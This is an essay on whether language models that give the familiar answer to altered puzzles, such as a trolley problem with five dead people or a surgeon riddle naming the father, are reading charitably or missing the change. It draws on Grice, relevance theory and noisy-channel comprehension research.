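# Are language models reading charitably when they answer the familiar version of an altered dilemma?

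## Altered dilemmas and the idea of cooperative reading

An altered dilemma keeps most of the wording of a well-known moral dilemma or puzzle but changes one detail, and with it the right answer. Large language models often answer an altered dilemma as if it were the familiar version. One explanation is that the model missed the change. Another is that it read the question as a cooperative listener would, inferring that the speaker probably meant the familiar version and answering that, much as it answers a misspelled question without remarking on the spelling.

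*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a collection of altered puzzles on GitHub, includes one in which a runaway trolley is heading towards "five dead people". A bystander can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where one living person is tied up. The question is whether the bystander should pull the lever.

In the familiar version of the trolley problem, the five people on the track are alive. Philippa Foot, the philosopher who devised the problem, took such cases to show that people's moral intuitions diverge, according to *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023). But in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged pulling the lever permissible, with the highest confidence score, because one death is better than five. If the five are already dead, the same reasoning favors leaving the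 lever alone, since pulling it kills the only living person on either track. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses on principle to steer a trolley at a bystander should now agree, so the altered dilemma is easier than the original, and arguably not a dilemma at all.

Most chatbots of the time got it wrong. In the November 2024 version of the collection, cpldcpu noted that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, both from OpenAI, had solved it. The note does not give the number of models tested or runs per model, so it is only a tester's remark. cpldcpu also wrote that models had kept improving, especially since OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers and can correct early mistakes as it reasons.

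Most items in the collection have nothing to do with morality. In one, the cat in Schrödinger's thought experiment is already dead when it goes into the box, and the question is how likely it is to be alive a day later. In another, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage only needs to get the goat across the river, but every model that cpldcpu tested gave the long solution to the original puzzle. cpldcpu attributes such errors to how often the originals appear in training data, and compares them with the Einstellung effect, the human habit of applying a practised routine to a problem it no longer fits. cpldcpu's standard throughout is that a model should solve each problem as written, which a defender of the models would dispute. The standard is also not always easy to apply, and cpldcpu concedes that there is "still some room for interpretation" in an altered version of the unexpected-hanging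 paradox.

An odd detail can also be deliberate. Ethicists routinely change the details of dilemmas. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* includes variants in which the five people are already near death and the one is a young child, or in which the five tied themselves to the track on purpose. Testers change details too, including in tests of current models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs a trick question, in which a horse is on a five-metre rope and its food is fifteen metres away, with a plain one in which the food is three metres away.

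### The surgeon riddle

The other stock example is a riddle from the 1970s. A boy and his father are in a car crash, and in the usual version the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon looks at the boy and refuses to operate, because "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle works because many people picture a surgeon as a man. The altered version says outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, which leaves nothing to explain.

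Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used this riddle in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, a short study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave several commercial models a mixture of lateral-thinking puzzles and well-known medical-ethics cases with slight changes. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where part of the team works, reports that some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother. One of the ethics cases altered a classic dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the altered case, the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

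The study by Soffer and colleagues is good evidence that commercial models in 2025 made this kind of error on cases with clinical content, but weak evidence of how common the error was. Its abstract presents the cases as illustrations and names only one model, ChatGPT-o1, which reasons step by step, so the kind of reasoning that cpldcpu credited with progress had not removed the problem. According to a passage quoted in Mind Matters' commentary on the study, *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025), the main table holds examples on which models struggled, while supplementary tables list each model's mistakes on each question and the results of running every question ten times across seven models. Because the researchers picked the examples for their difficulty to the models, they cannot give a general error rate, whatever the supplement shows for these particular questions.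 The hospital's account is no more exact than "some" and "many".

Riley Goodside wrote a blunter form of the riddle, which begins "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, tried it on Anthropic's then-new model, Claude Sonnet 4, which replied that the boy must have two fathers. Willison was reading through Anthropic's system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user types anything. The prompt for the previous model, Claude 3.7, had told it to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before going on, to make sure that the puzzle was not a new variant. Anthropic evidently wanted the model to notice such changes, and did not regard answering the familiar version as a courtesy to the user.

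### What speakers mean and what they say

The idea of cooperative reading comes mainly from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he observed that conversation is normally a joint effort with some shared purpose. He turned this into a rough rule, the cooperative principle, under which speakers expect one another to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at each stage.

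Grice placed four groups of maxims under this principle and compared each to practical help. Quantity requires saying as much as the purpose needs and no more, though Grice had doubts about the second half. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Quality requires speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for, just as a helper should not pass salt to a cook who needs sugar. Relation has a single maxim, to be relevant. A cook mixing a cake has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. Manner requires speaking clearly, briefly, in good order and without ambiguity. In one of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding to the score of a song, instead of simply writing "sang", and readers conclude that the performance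 was dreadful.

That conclusion is an implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys beyond what the words literally say. In his simplest case, a driver standing by a car says that it is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or that it sells petrol, but the remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought this was at least possible, and the driver can work this out. In general, the listener has no reason to think that the speaker has stopped cooperating, and sees that the remark is cooperative only if the speaker also believes some second thing. The speaker knows that the listener can see this and does nothing to prevent the inference, so the listener concludes that the speaker means the second thing as well. The listener relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the context, background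 knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share all of these.

People read cooperatively all the time, mostly without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which people normally answer by closing the door rather than saying yes.

Grice's theory does not cover slips of the pen, however. It explains how people mean more than they say, while a defense of the models needs to explain how people fail to say what they meant. In the garage example, the driver adds something to the passer-by's words, as the passer-by intends. A listener who corrects a slip replaces a word, which the speaker never intended. So the defense can borrow Grice's presumption that the speaker is sensible and has a purpose, but it needs a further premise about how likely slips are. It also inherits a lack of determinacy, which the Stanford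 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists among the problems for theories of this type. Grice himself allowed that the possible explanations of a remark may form an open list. The cooperative principle alone does not settle whether five dead people on a trolley track are a slip, a joke or a test of attention.

The cooperative-reading defense compares the dead-people trolley to a typo. Someone who asks a chatbot how to keep an egg yoke runny gets advice about yolks, and nobody complains that the model ignored the word "yoke", because it answered the question the person evidently had. Similarly, almost everyone who describes a trolley, a lever, five people on one track and one on the other wants to discuss the trolley problem. A sensible person wouldn't need help deciding what to do about a trolley heading for five corpses, so the writer most likely misremembered the text or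 ran ahead to what would happen to the five. The defense applies the same reasoning to the surgeon riddle. A person who asks how something is possible presumably thinks there is something to explain, and only the familiar version contains anything to explain. On this view, a model that replies "pull the lever" or "she is his mother" has read the text and disregarded an error in it. The strength of this inference depends on how often people make such slips compared with how often they change a dilemma on purpose.

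### Four ways to respond

Arguments about the defense easily go wrong because "answering the familiar version" covers more than one behaviour. Suppose the five people on the trolley track are already dead. A model can give a literal answer and say to leave the lever alone, because pulling it would kill someone and save no one. It can offer a flagged repair, pointing out that the text has dead people on the track, assuming the writer meant living ones, and answering on that basis. It can answer both versions, with one verdict if the five are dead and another if they are alive. Or it can make a silent substitution, recommending pulling the lever to save five lives without mentioning that the text differs from the usual version.

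The typo comparison supports flagged repair and answering both versions fairly well, since both show the user which question the model was answering. It supports silent substitution less well. Silently correcting "yoke" hides nothing that matters because both spellings lead to the same advice about eggs, whereas the two readings of an altered dilemma lead to opposite answers.

Silent substitution is also the hardest response to interpret. A flagged repair gives evidence that the model registered the change, but a silent one reads the same whether the model inferred the speaker's intent or, as the rival recall account holds, produced a stored answer to a text that looked familiar. In a conversation shared from the chat service of Mistral AI, a French developer, a user entered Goodside's version of the riddle, which describes the surgeon as emphatically male. The model replied that the surgeon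 was the boy's mother and added that the riddle challenges the assumption that a surgeon must be male. The reply does not indicate how the model handled the user's description of the surgeon.

Some replies fall between the four. In one of the Claude Sonnet 4 transcripts posted by Willison (simonw, 2025), the model first proposed that the boy had two fathers, one of whom was "the man who died in the crash", although the prompt contains no crash. It acknowledged only further down that this version specifies a male surgeon. The model had accepted the altered fact but kept the rest of the familiar story, including the expectation of a twist. Recall would produce that mixture, but so would a reader filling in what a forgetful speaker had left out. When the user asked why the surgeon could not simply be the boy's dad, the model agreed that he could.

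In another transcript, simonw restored the old instruction about classic puzzles. The model quoted the premise and remarked that it contained "an important modification", but still answered that the boy had two fathers. When prompted further, it suggested that the surgeon was the boy's grandfather, and then that there were two different boys. It gave the literal answer only after a third hint, which included advice to think step by step.

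## The case that models are reading the speaker charitably

When people post a chatbot's wrong answer to an altered riddle online, someone often defends the chatbot. In one thread, the riddle was about a man and his cousin who are in a car crash. The man dies, and the surgeon won't operate on the cousin because "he's my son". This version has no puzzle, since the man who died was only the patient's cousin, but the chatbot replied that the surgeon was the mother and that the riddle plays on a stereotype. A defender answered that people also recognise something at a glance and don't check the wording, because they assume that the speaker isn't trying to trick them. The defender often mistyped prompts, was glad that the model answered the intended question anyway, and regarded the behaviour as a feature.

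A critic in the thread compared the chatbot's reply to answering "Achilles" when someone asks who was the hero of the battle with the Trojan Cow. That comparison arguably supports the charitable reading, because anyone who asks about a Trojan Cow almost certainly means the horse, and a friend would answer about the horse, probably after joking about the cow. Commenters have also defended models' answers to a viral question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, arguing that the models took it for a genuine question.

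In *The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton team found that nine models did much worse on riddles with the trick taken out than on genuine ones. The team then considered a defense similar to charitable reading, that the models might be behaving rationally. Texts that look like riddles nearly always call for an inventive answer, so a model that has learned this will usually be right to give one. The team replied that it doesn't matter what the habit is called, because the models still didn't check whether the problem in front of them needed a trick.

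That is a fair reply to the argument as the team put it, but their argument is only about what riddles are usually like. The cooperative-reading defense is about what a particular person probably meant by particular words, so a model that fits it has to take those words into account. This is a stronger claim than that models guess well about riddles, which also makes it easier to test.

### From a garbled retelling to the familiar answer

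Most people who type out the trolley problem or the river crossing write from memory and leave out a condition that seems too obvious to mention. Rereading doesn't help much. Skilled readers routinely overlook a doubled "the" or a missing "to", and a writer who knows the puzzle by heart will mentally fill in the missing rule without noticing that it isn't on the page.

It is hard to say how often people drop a premise from a famous puzzle by mistake. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, point out that slips are common but most kinds are individually rare, so researchers struggle to estimate their rates. Dropping a premise is presumably one of the rare kinds.

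Someone who types something very close to a famous dilemma may be a student with an essay to write, or may half remember the problem from a podcast. The next step in the defense is to assume that nearly all of these people want the famous version, and that only a small minority of users change the details on purpose.

Listeners rarely announce that they have corrected someone, and it would be tiresome if they always did. In MIT News' *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*, the linguist Roger Levy says that people correct errors whenever they take in a sentence, mostly without noticing, and that if they didn't, every mistake would throw them off. A model that answers a misspelled question without comment is following the same custom.

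Together, these steps imply that the familiar answer serves most askers. If a student forgets to type the rule that the farmer's boat holds only one passenger, a literal reply would be to load everything and row across, which is correct but useless to the student. On this view, models score poorly on collections such as *Misguided Attention* because the items are all deliberate alterations, which represent only the few askers whom the familiar answer serves badly. A model could fail most of the items and still give most of its real users what they wanted.

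The step about courtesy is the weakest part of the defense, because it has to justify not mentioning the correction as well as making it. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models analyse language and literature, includes deliberate typos and confusing phrasing, and a successful answer has to recover the intended meaning where possible. That requirement agrees with the defense, but a successful answer must also explain any ambiguity that remains, which a model fails to do when it silently substitutes the familiar version. The paper lists offering a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording as a recurring error, and its examples include missed alterations to well-known literary passages.

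### Noisy-channel inference

Psycholinguists have a theory of how likely a slip is, which Grice's account leaves out. They borrow it from Claude Shannon's work on communication, in which a sender puts a message into a channel, noise in the channel may corrupt it, and the receiver has to work out the original message. In language, this noise can be a speaker's slip, a typing error, a loud café or a reader's lapse of attention.

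Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, state the inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(received | intended)

The left side is the probability that the speaker meant a certain message, given the text that arrived. It is proportional to the prior, which is the probability that anyone would want to send that message, times the likelihood, which is the probability that the message, if intended, would come out as this text. To compare two candidate messages, a reader computes this product for each and takes the ratio.

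Earlier theories of how people understand sentences mostly assumed that the reader receives exactly the right words. Levy (2008) dropped that assumption in *A noisy-channel model of rational human sentence comprehension under uncertain input*. In Levy's model, the reader considers every string of words that might have been the real one, but gives less weight to strings further from the printed text. The probability of an edit falls exponentially, at an adjustable rate, with its Levenshtein distance, which is the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another.

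One consequence, which matters a good deal for altered dilemmas, is that a reader's expectations can override even a grammatical sentence. Levy's example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," which means that the man was hunting and the deer ran off. But in experiments by Christianson and colleagues in 2001, readers who couldn't go back over such sentences often reported both that the man hunted the deer and that the deer ran into the woods. No grammatical reading yields both, though one would if the sentence had one more word, as in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods."

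Levy tested this explanation on 22 sets of sentences from those experiments, using a small grammar with probabilities estimated from parsed English texts. At each of nine noise levels, interpretations with an added pronoun were always at least as common among the model's hundred most probable for the original sentences as for versions with a clarifying comma after "hunted".

An altered dilemma is grammatical and has a clear meaning, so a defender of the charitable account can cite Levy's point that readers may correct a text even when it has no visible error. Levy also mentions that a fuller model might cover well-formed utterances that the speaker did not intend, which Levy treats as a kind of noise. The 2008 model doesn't cover them, though. It edits words within a sentence, and the defender, not Levy, extends the idea to the premises of a puzzle.

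*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) tested the theory on people recruited online. Participants read implausible sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and answered questions such as whether the daughter received something. Someone who answers yes has mentally supplied a missing "to".

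The participants repaired a missing word more readily than an extra one. Most people who read "The businessman benefitted the tax law" will supply "from". "The tax law benefitted from the businessman" is just as odd, but fewer people will take the "from" out. Gibson and colleagues had predicted this from the size principle. A dropped word must be one of the few in the sentence, but a word added by accident could be almost any word in the language, so any particular addition is improbable. By the same reasoning, the charitable-reading defense should be stronger for a puzzle that has lost a rule than for one that has gained a word such as "dead".

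The number of changes needed to make a sentence sensible also mattered. According to MIT News, readers kept the literal meaning about half the time when one change was enough, and about 97% of the time when the sentence needed two, as "Onto the cat jumped a table" does. Human charity of this kind is therefore fairly cautious, even when the literal meaning is absurd.

Participants also made more repairs when the other sentences contained more errors, and fewer when many of those sentences had strange meanings. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues varied the kind of error. They asked people to retype 95 sentences, presented as transcripts of someone's speech, and to correct any that the speaker hadn't intended. In the larger of two experiments, with 880 participants, people who had seen sentences with dropped words were more likely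 to infer a dropped word than people who had seen a mixture of errors. Swapped words had a similar effect, but the result for inserted words was unclear.

In a recent study, Qian and Levy had people correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant "gifts" or "is". Leaving the "s" off "gifts" changes fewer letters than writing "are" for "is", but in real speech people get the verb wrong more often. Participants' corrections reflected those real error rates, together with their sense of what a writer would want to convey. If charitable reading works this way, a reader is justified in correcting an altered dilemma to the familiar version only if the difference is small and is also a mistake that people actually make.

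The human evidence is open to another interpretation. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy-Channel Inference* describes non-literal readings as firmly established but their source as controversial. Some researchers think the error occurs when readers derive a sentence's meaning from its form. Others think readers interpret the sentence correctly and go wrong only later, when they answer the experimenter's question. On this second view, people in these experiments are not repairing the sentence, so comparing models to them gives less support to the claim that models read charitably.

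### A river crossing with a missing rule

Suppose someone types the puzzle about the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage but leaves out the limit on what the boat can carry. Taken literally, the puzzle is trivial, because the farmer can take everything across in one trip. With the usual limit, it takes seven crossings. It isn't clear which puzzle the person meant.

The figures that follow are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works. Of all the people who type a near-copy of this puzzle, 99% mean the familiar one and 1% mean an altered one. Of those who mean the familiar puzzle, 5% drop this rule by accident. Of those who mean an altered puzzle, half write exactly this text and the others change something else. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives:

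- familiar puzzle, garbled: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495
- altered puzzle, typed as meant: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The odds are about 10 to 1 that the person made a slip, so a reader who corrects the text will usually be right.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The odds fall to about even if either only one person in 200 would drop the rule by accident, instead of one in 20, or people who want an altered puzzle make up 9% of those typing it, instead of 1%. On a benchmark of altered puzzles, the writers meant every question as written, and a model that knew this would have no reason to correct the wording. The defense therefore also requires that the model doesn't know it is taking a test.

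The formula also doesn't determine how a model should reply. If the odds are 10 to 1 that an asker meant the familiar puzzle, about one asker in eleven meant the text literally. A seven-crossing answer that doesn't mention the reinterpretation gives that person a solution to a different problem. Adding a sentence to say that the answer assumes the familiar version would serve both kinds of asker. So even if the inference is sound, it justifies a belief about what the person meant, but not leaving that assumption unstated.

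A misspelling is a much easier case. If someone types "surgoen", the literal reading has a prior of zero because nobody means "surgoen", so correcting it is the better reading however rare the slip is. "Yoke" is a real word, but in a question about keeping eggs runny its prior is also close to zero. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) makes a similar distinction in its guidance for a labelling task. When a typo produces a meaningless word, the labeller should restore the original. A changed number is different because the new number may still make sense and may turn the text into another question.

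Altered puzzles often change that kind of detail. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) simplified 97 well-known puzzles with small edits. One original has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can pair off with a yellow one and turn maroon, which leaves every chameleon maroon. Some models answered puzzles like this with a near-copy of the original solution, at times without acknowledging the difference. The researchers counted 22 of the 97 puzzles on which OpenAI's o1 gave a wrong answer of this type.

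A defender could say that people often misremember numbers. In the same study, Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the simplified puzzles with the same logic but a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans switching allegiance between Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea. Every model did better on these versions. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, and the stronger o3 from 75% to 80%. The defender can explain this too. Someone trying to retell the chameleon puzzle wouldn't write about Arsenal fans by accident, so the likelihood of a slip in the formula falls sharply and the literal reading becomes the more probable one.

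Malek and colleagues took the improvement as evidence that the models had memorised the originals. Memorisation would explain it, since the new wording no longer resembles the stored text, but so would charitable reading. The result therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, though it does count against a third, that the models can't do the easier reasoning.

### Signs that models repair what they read

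The defense depends on models sometimes making this kind of inference, and there is some evidence that they do. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on implausible sentences modelled on those of Gibson and colleagues. ChatGPT interpreted 74% of them non-literally, far more than the plausible ones. Like people, it was more likely to interpret a sentence non-literally when that meant supplying a missing "to" than when it meant removing an extra one. Vicuna, another chatbot of the period, did not show this sensitivity to sentence structure.

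This is probably the best support for the defense, even though the model is now very old. A sentence about a mother, a daughter and a candle has no famous original, so the model probably wasn't repeating a stored answer to a well-known text. The result shows that a chatbot can weigh a plausible meaning against a possible slip, at least in its answers, but it doesn't show whether models do the same with altered dilemmas.

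Models of GPT-3.5's generation could repair ordinary typos, but imperfectly. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 88.8% of common-sense questions correctly when key words contained deliberate typos. Accuracy rose to 92.0% when the model first corrected the typos and was then given the corrected questions. This modest gain suggests that making the repair an explicit step can help the model as well as the user.

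Models sometimes use the language of charitable reading. In experiments for *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers asked a model a simple question and secretly replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word as it wrote. When "doormat" appeared in its answer about the number of letters in the English alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, called the word a probable typo and told the user what "you likely meant".

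Here a model treated an odd word as an error and offered a correction, which has the form of a flagged repair. But the researchers had inserted the word into the model's own output, and the model wrongly attributed it to the user. A phrase such as "you likely meant" is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything about the speaker.

### What the defense requires

A familiar answer counts as charitable reading only if the altered words affect how the model produces it. The model needn't mention the change or have anything like conscious notice of it, since people often miss a typo and still take the sentence as the writer intended. Human readers seem to show such an effect when they slow down at "tossed" in "The coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee". Levy's explanation is that the word makes them doubt what they read earlier, because "smiled as the player tossed" would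 be much more natural. If the missing boat rule has no effect on how a model arrives at seven crossings, the model has not corrected an apparent error.

To read the speaker charitably, a model has to register the change and also judge it to be an error. Claude Sonnet 4 remarked on the modified surgeon riddle and still gave the boy two fathers. It had registered the change but accepted it as part of the riddle, so it was not excusing a mistake by the speaker.

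Finally, a model that reads charitably would have to take the question literally when the speaker is unlikely to have made an error. A model with a fixed habit of giving the familiar answer would not do this, so experimenters can distinguish the two by changing the circumstances while keeping the puzzle the same. The readers in the study by Gibson and colleagues adjusted in a similar way, making fewer repairs when strange meanings were common. A charitable model should give the seven-crossing answer to a stranger who seems to be typing from memory, and the one-crossing answer to someone who has already welcomed literal answers to five other altered puzzles.

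## The case that a cooperative reader would have noticed the change

The cooperative-reading defense relies on the listener presuming that speakers are sensible. But such a listener would also presume that speakers choose their words for a reason, which the defense has trouble accounting for. When someone types "five dead people" into a trolley problem, the word "dead" reverses the answer, and a reader who still recommends pulling the lever hasn't taken it into account.

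Grice listed four ways in which a speaker can fail to follow a maxim: breaking it quietly and misleading people, openly declining to cooperate, facing a clash between two maxims, or breaking one so blatantly that the listener looks for a further meaning. Grice did not call the list complete, but it does not include slips, and in all four cases the speaker has chosen the words. This holds even for irony. When someone whose friend has just betrayed a secret says "X is a fine friend", the listener works out the opposite meaning by asking why the speaker would say that, not by assuming that the speaker misspoke.

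### Relation, quantity and manner

The maxim of relation requires a contribution to be relevant. In the altered trolley problem, the question is whether to pull the lever, and "dead" is more relevant to that than anything else in the text. The surgeon riddle is less clear-cut. The clause "who is the boy's father" is certainly relevant, because it answers the question of why the surgeon calls the boy his son. But a question that contains its own answer is odd, so someone who defends the models' reading as charitable can also appeal to relation. The trolley question, though easy, still has an answer worth giving.

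The maxim of Quantity is a bigger problem for the claim that models are reading charitably. Speakers leave out what listeners will assume anyway. *The Role of Inference in Diachronic Change in Conversational Implicature* summarises the linguist Stephen Levinson's rule that listeners fill in a general description with the stereotypical case. Readers will therefore assume that "five people" on a track are alive, so a writer has no need to mention it unless the people are dead.

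Listeners look for a purpose even in details they don't need. *Developmental Changes in Children's Processing of Redundant Modifiers in Definite Object Descriptions* gives the example of a mother who tells her son to be careful with "the big wine gum" when there is only one. He doesn't need "big" to know which sweet she means, so he can work out that she is warning him about choking.

Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested how readers interpret seemingly redundant remarks in short stories about everyday routines. In one story, John goes grocery shopping, and then "He paid the cashier!" Shoppers nearly always pay, so the remark seems to add nothing. Readers tended to make sense of it by concluding that John doesn't usually pay. They were far less likely to draw this conclusion when the sentence had no exclamation mark and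 no phrase showing that the speaker particularly wanted to mention it.

That second result limits the objection, because people let plenty of dull details pass and so a cooperative reader doesn't find a purpose in every word. But readers could have guessed that the cashier was paid, while nothing in the rest of the trolley problem would let them guess that the five were dead.

A defender of the charitable reading can reply that an unexpected word is also more likely to be a mistake. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a recent version of noisy-channel theory, uses the term surprisal for how far an outcome departs from expectation. "Dead" has a high surprisal as a description of someone on a trolley track, so it is the most informative word in the prompt if the writer meant it, but also the word a reader has most reason to suspect. The maxim of quantity shows how much a reader loses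 by wrongly discarding the word, but not how likely the word is to be an accident.

Manner concerns how a speaker puts things. In Levinson's version, an unusual way of saying something conveys an unusual message. This gives a reader little reason to notice "dead", a short and ordinary word, but a strong reason to notice the wording of Goodside's riddle about the emphatically male surgeon. Like the exclamation mark after John's visit to the cashier, "emphatically" shows that the writer wanted the reader to notice.

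How much weight a detail deserves also depends on who supplied it. In the experiments for *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, three quarters of one speaker's instructions contained an unnecessary adjective, and the rest either left out a necessary one or used the wrong noun, such as "toothbrush" for "hairbrush". Listeners interpreted adjectives differently depending on how reliable they thought the speaker was. A reader therefore has more reason to doubt "dead" in a prompt full of mistakes than in a cleanly typed one.

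### Relevance theory

Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber tried to replace all of Grice's maxims with a single principle of relevance. In *Outline of Relevance Theory*, they describe information as relevant to someone when it interacts with what that person already believes. It may combine with an existing belief to give a new conclusion, strengthen a belief, or contradict and eliminate one. Information is more relevant when these effects are greater and when it takes less effort to process.

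Their example of elimination is a person who wakes to a pattering on the roof, assumes it's raining, then looks out of the window and sees that the noise came from falling leaves. Similarly, a reader who recognises the trolley problem assumes that five lives are at stake, and the word "dead" removes that assumption along with the reason for pulling the lever. One extra word takes little effort to read, so by this standard it is highly relevant.

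Wilson and Sperber also describe a detail that isn't worth the effort of processing. Someone who plans to stay at home if it rains learns that "It's raining and there's grass on the lawn". The grass doesn't affect the decision to stay at home. If the five people on the track were wearing blue coats, a reader could safely skip that detail too. So under their theory, a cooperative reader can skip details only if they don't change the conclusion.

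The defense can use relevance theory too. A speaker who asks for attention implies that the message is worth the effort and is as easy to understand as the speaker can make it. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) recommends that listeners try interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough. For most readers of a trolley problem, the familiar version comes to mind first. Speakers who don't want the obvious interpretation are supposed to reword. "The football team gathered round their coach" suggests a trainer, so a speaker who means the vehicle should say "bus". By the same logic, someone who wants to ask about corpses in a trolley problem should make that plain.

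The phrase "five dead people" makes the change plain. "Coach" can mean a trainer or a bus, but "dead people" doesn't fit the ordinary trolley problem. Wilson and Sperber's procedure also starts with the meaning of the words and fills it out by the easiest route, so a reader who answers a different text from memory isn't following it, however easy that is.

Their theory allows for loose talk, such as giving the distance from London to Nottingham as 120 miles when it is really 118. A defender might then take "dead" to mean "as good as dead", as in "you're a dead man". This may be the best charitable reading of the prompt, because it keeps the word. But cpldcpu's version puts "one living person" on the other track, and that contrast makes little sense if the five are also alive.

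Sperber's *Understanding verbal understanding* describes how a listener can accept the first interpretation too quickly. At a party, Carol tells John, "It's late." John has been worrying about a delivery, so he first thinks she means that the delivery is late. A naive listener would stop there, but a more careful one would realise that Carol doesn't know about the delivery, so she couldn't have expected him to think of it. He would then conclude that she wants to go home.

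Asking what the writer could have expected a reader to understand separates altered dilemmas quite well. Someone who left out the limit on the farmer's boat could easily have expected a reader to think of the familiar puzzle, because people who know a puzzle by heart tend to assume that others know it. But it's hard to see how someone who wrote "dead" for one track and "living" for the other could have expected a reader to picture six living people.

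### How often would someone type "dead" by accident?

The noisy-channel formula can put a number on this. Suppose, as with the river crossing, that 99% of people who type something close to the trolley problem mean the ordinary one. The other 1% want the five to be dead, and half of those would write exactly this text. The literal reading then scores 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If *s* is the chance that someone who means the ordinary problem writes "dead" by accident, repairing the text is the better guess only if:

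0.99 × *s* > 0.005, which means *s* > 0.00505

That is about 1 in 200, the same break-even point as for the missing boat rule. It was easy to believe that one person in 20 would forget the boat rule, but it is much harder to believe that one person in 200, meaning to describe the usual trolley problem, would say that the five people were already dead. Nobody seems to have measured how often people make this mistake. If the true figure were 1 in 2,000, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favor of the literal reading.

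A defender could dispute the 1% instead. If only one asker in 1,000 wants a trolley problem about corpses, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2,000. Both quantities are small and uncertain, and the answer depends on which is smaller.

The word "living" makes repair harder to justify, because someone who meant the ordinary problem would also have had to add that word by accident. Suppose that one in ten of the people who accidentally wrote "dead" went on to write "living" for the other track. Then the accidental "dead" would have to occur in one prompt in 20, rather than one in 200, before repair became the better guess. The human readers in the study by Gibson and colleagues were also reluctant to repair a sentence that needed two changes.

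### Which alterations could be slips?

Some changes to a dilemma are much easier for a person to make by mistake than others. The table lists the changes from the most plausible mistake to the least. The order is a judgment, though experiments support parts of it.

| Alteration | Example | How likely as a slip | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "surgoen" | Very likely | Correct it silently |
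| Misspelling that happens to be a real word | "yoke" for "yolk" | Likely | Correct it silently if the context leaves no doubt |
| Omitted constraint | No limit on the farmer's boat | Fairly likely from memory | Answer the familiar puzzle and say so |
| Changed number | 15 purple chameleons, not 13 | Depends on the number | Answer as written and mention the original |
| Inserted adjective | Five "dead" people | Unlikely | Give the literal answer |
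| Explicit denial | "This is not the usual riddle" | Almost impossible | Give the literal answer |

The best-supported part of the order is that omissions rank above insertions. *A model of rational interlocutors* treats dropping one short word as such a common error that its noise model favors the literal reading only slightly. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* found the same asymmetry in ChatGPT, which read 92% of implausible sentences non-literally when a missing "to" would explain them, and an estimated 56%, based on its overall average, when an extra "to" would.

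Swapping two words is another unlikely slip. "The girl was kicked by the ball" makes sense if "girl" and "ball" change places, but Ryskin and colleagues note that readers repair such sentences less often than those with a missing "to". In the surgeon riddle, a muddled storyteller might attach the father from the familiar version to the wrong person, but that would be a swap, and the storyteller would also have to add a new clause about the surgeon. Blurting out the punchline would be a more natural mistake, but the storyteller would then say that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

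It's hard to tell how likely a changed number is to be an accident. Qian and Levy found that people's corrections follow how often an error really occurs, not how many letters it changes, so a changed digit isn't a likely accident just because the edit is small. A wrong number of purple chameleons could easily be an accident, because hardly anyone remembers that there were 13. An accident is less likely in the trolley problem, since most people remember that the trolley threatens five. Even someone who misremembered the chameleons would benefit from learning that the puzzle as typed has a different answer.

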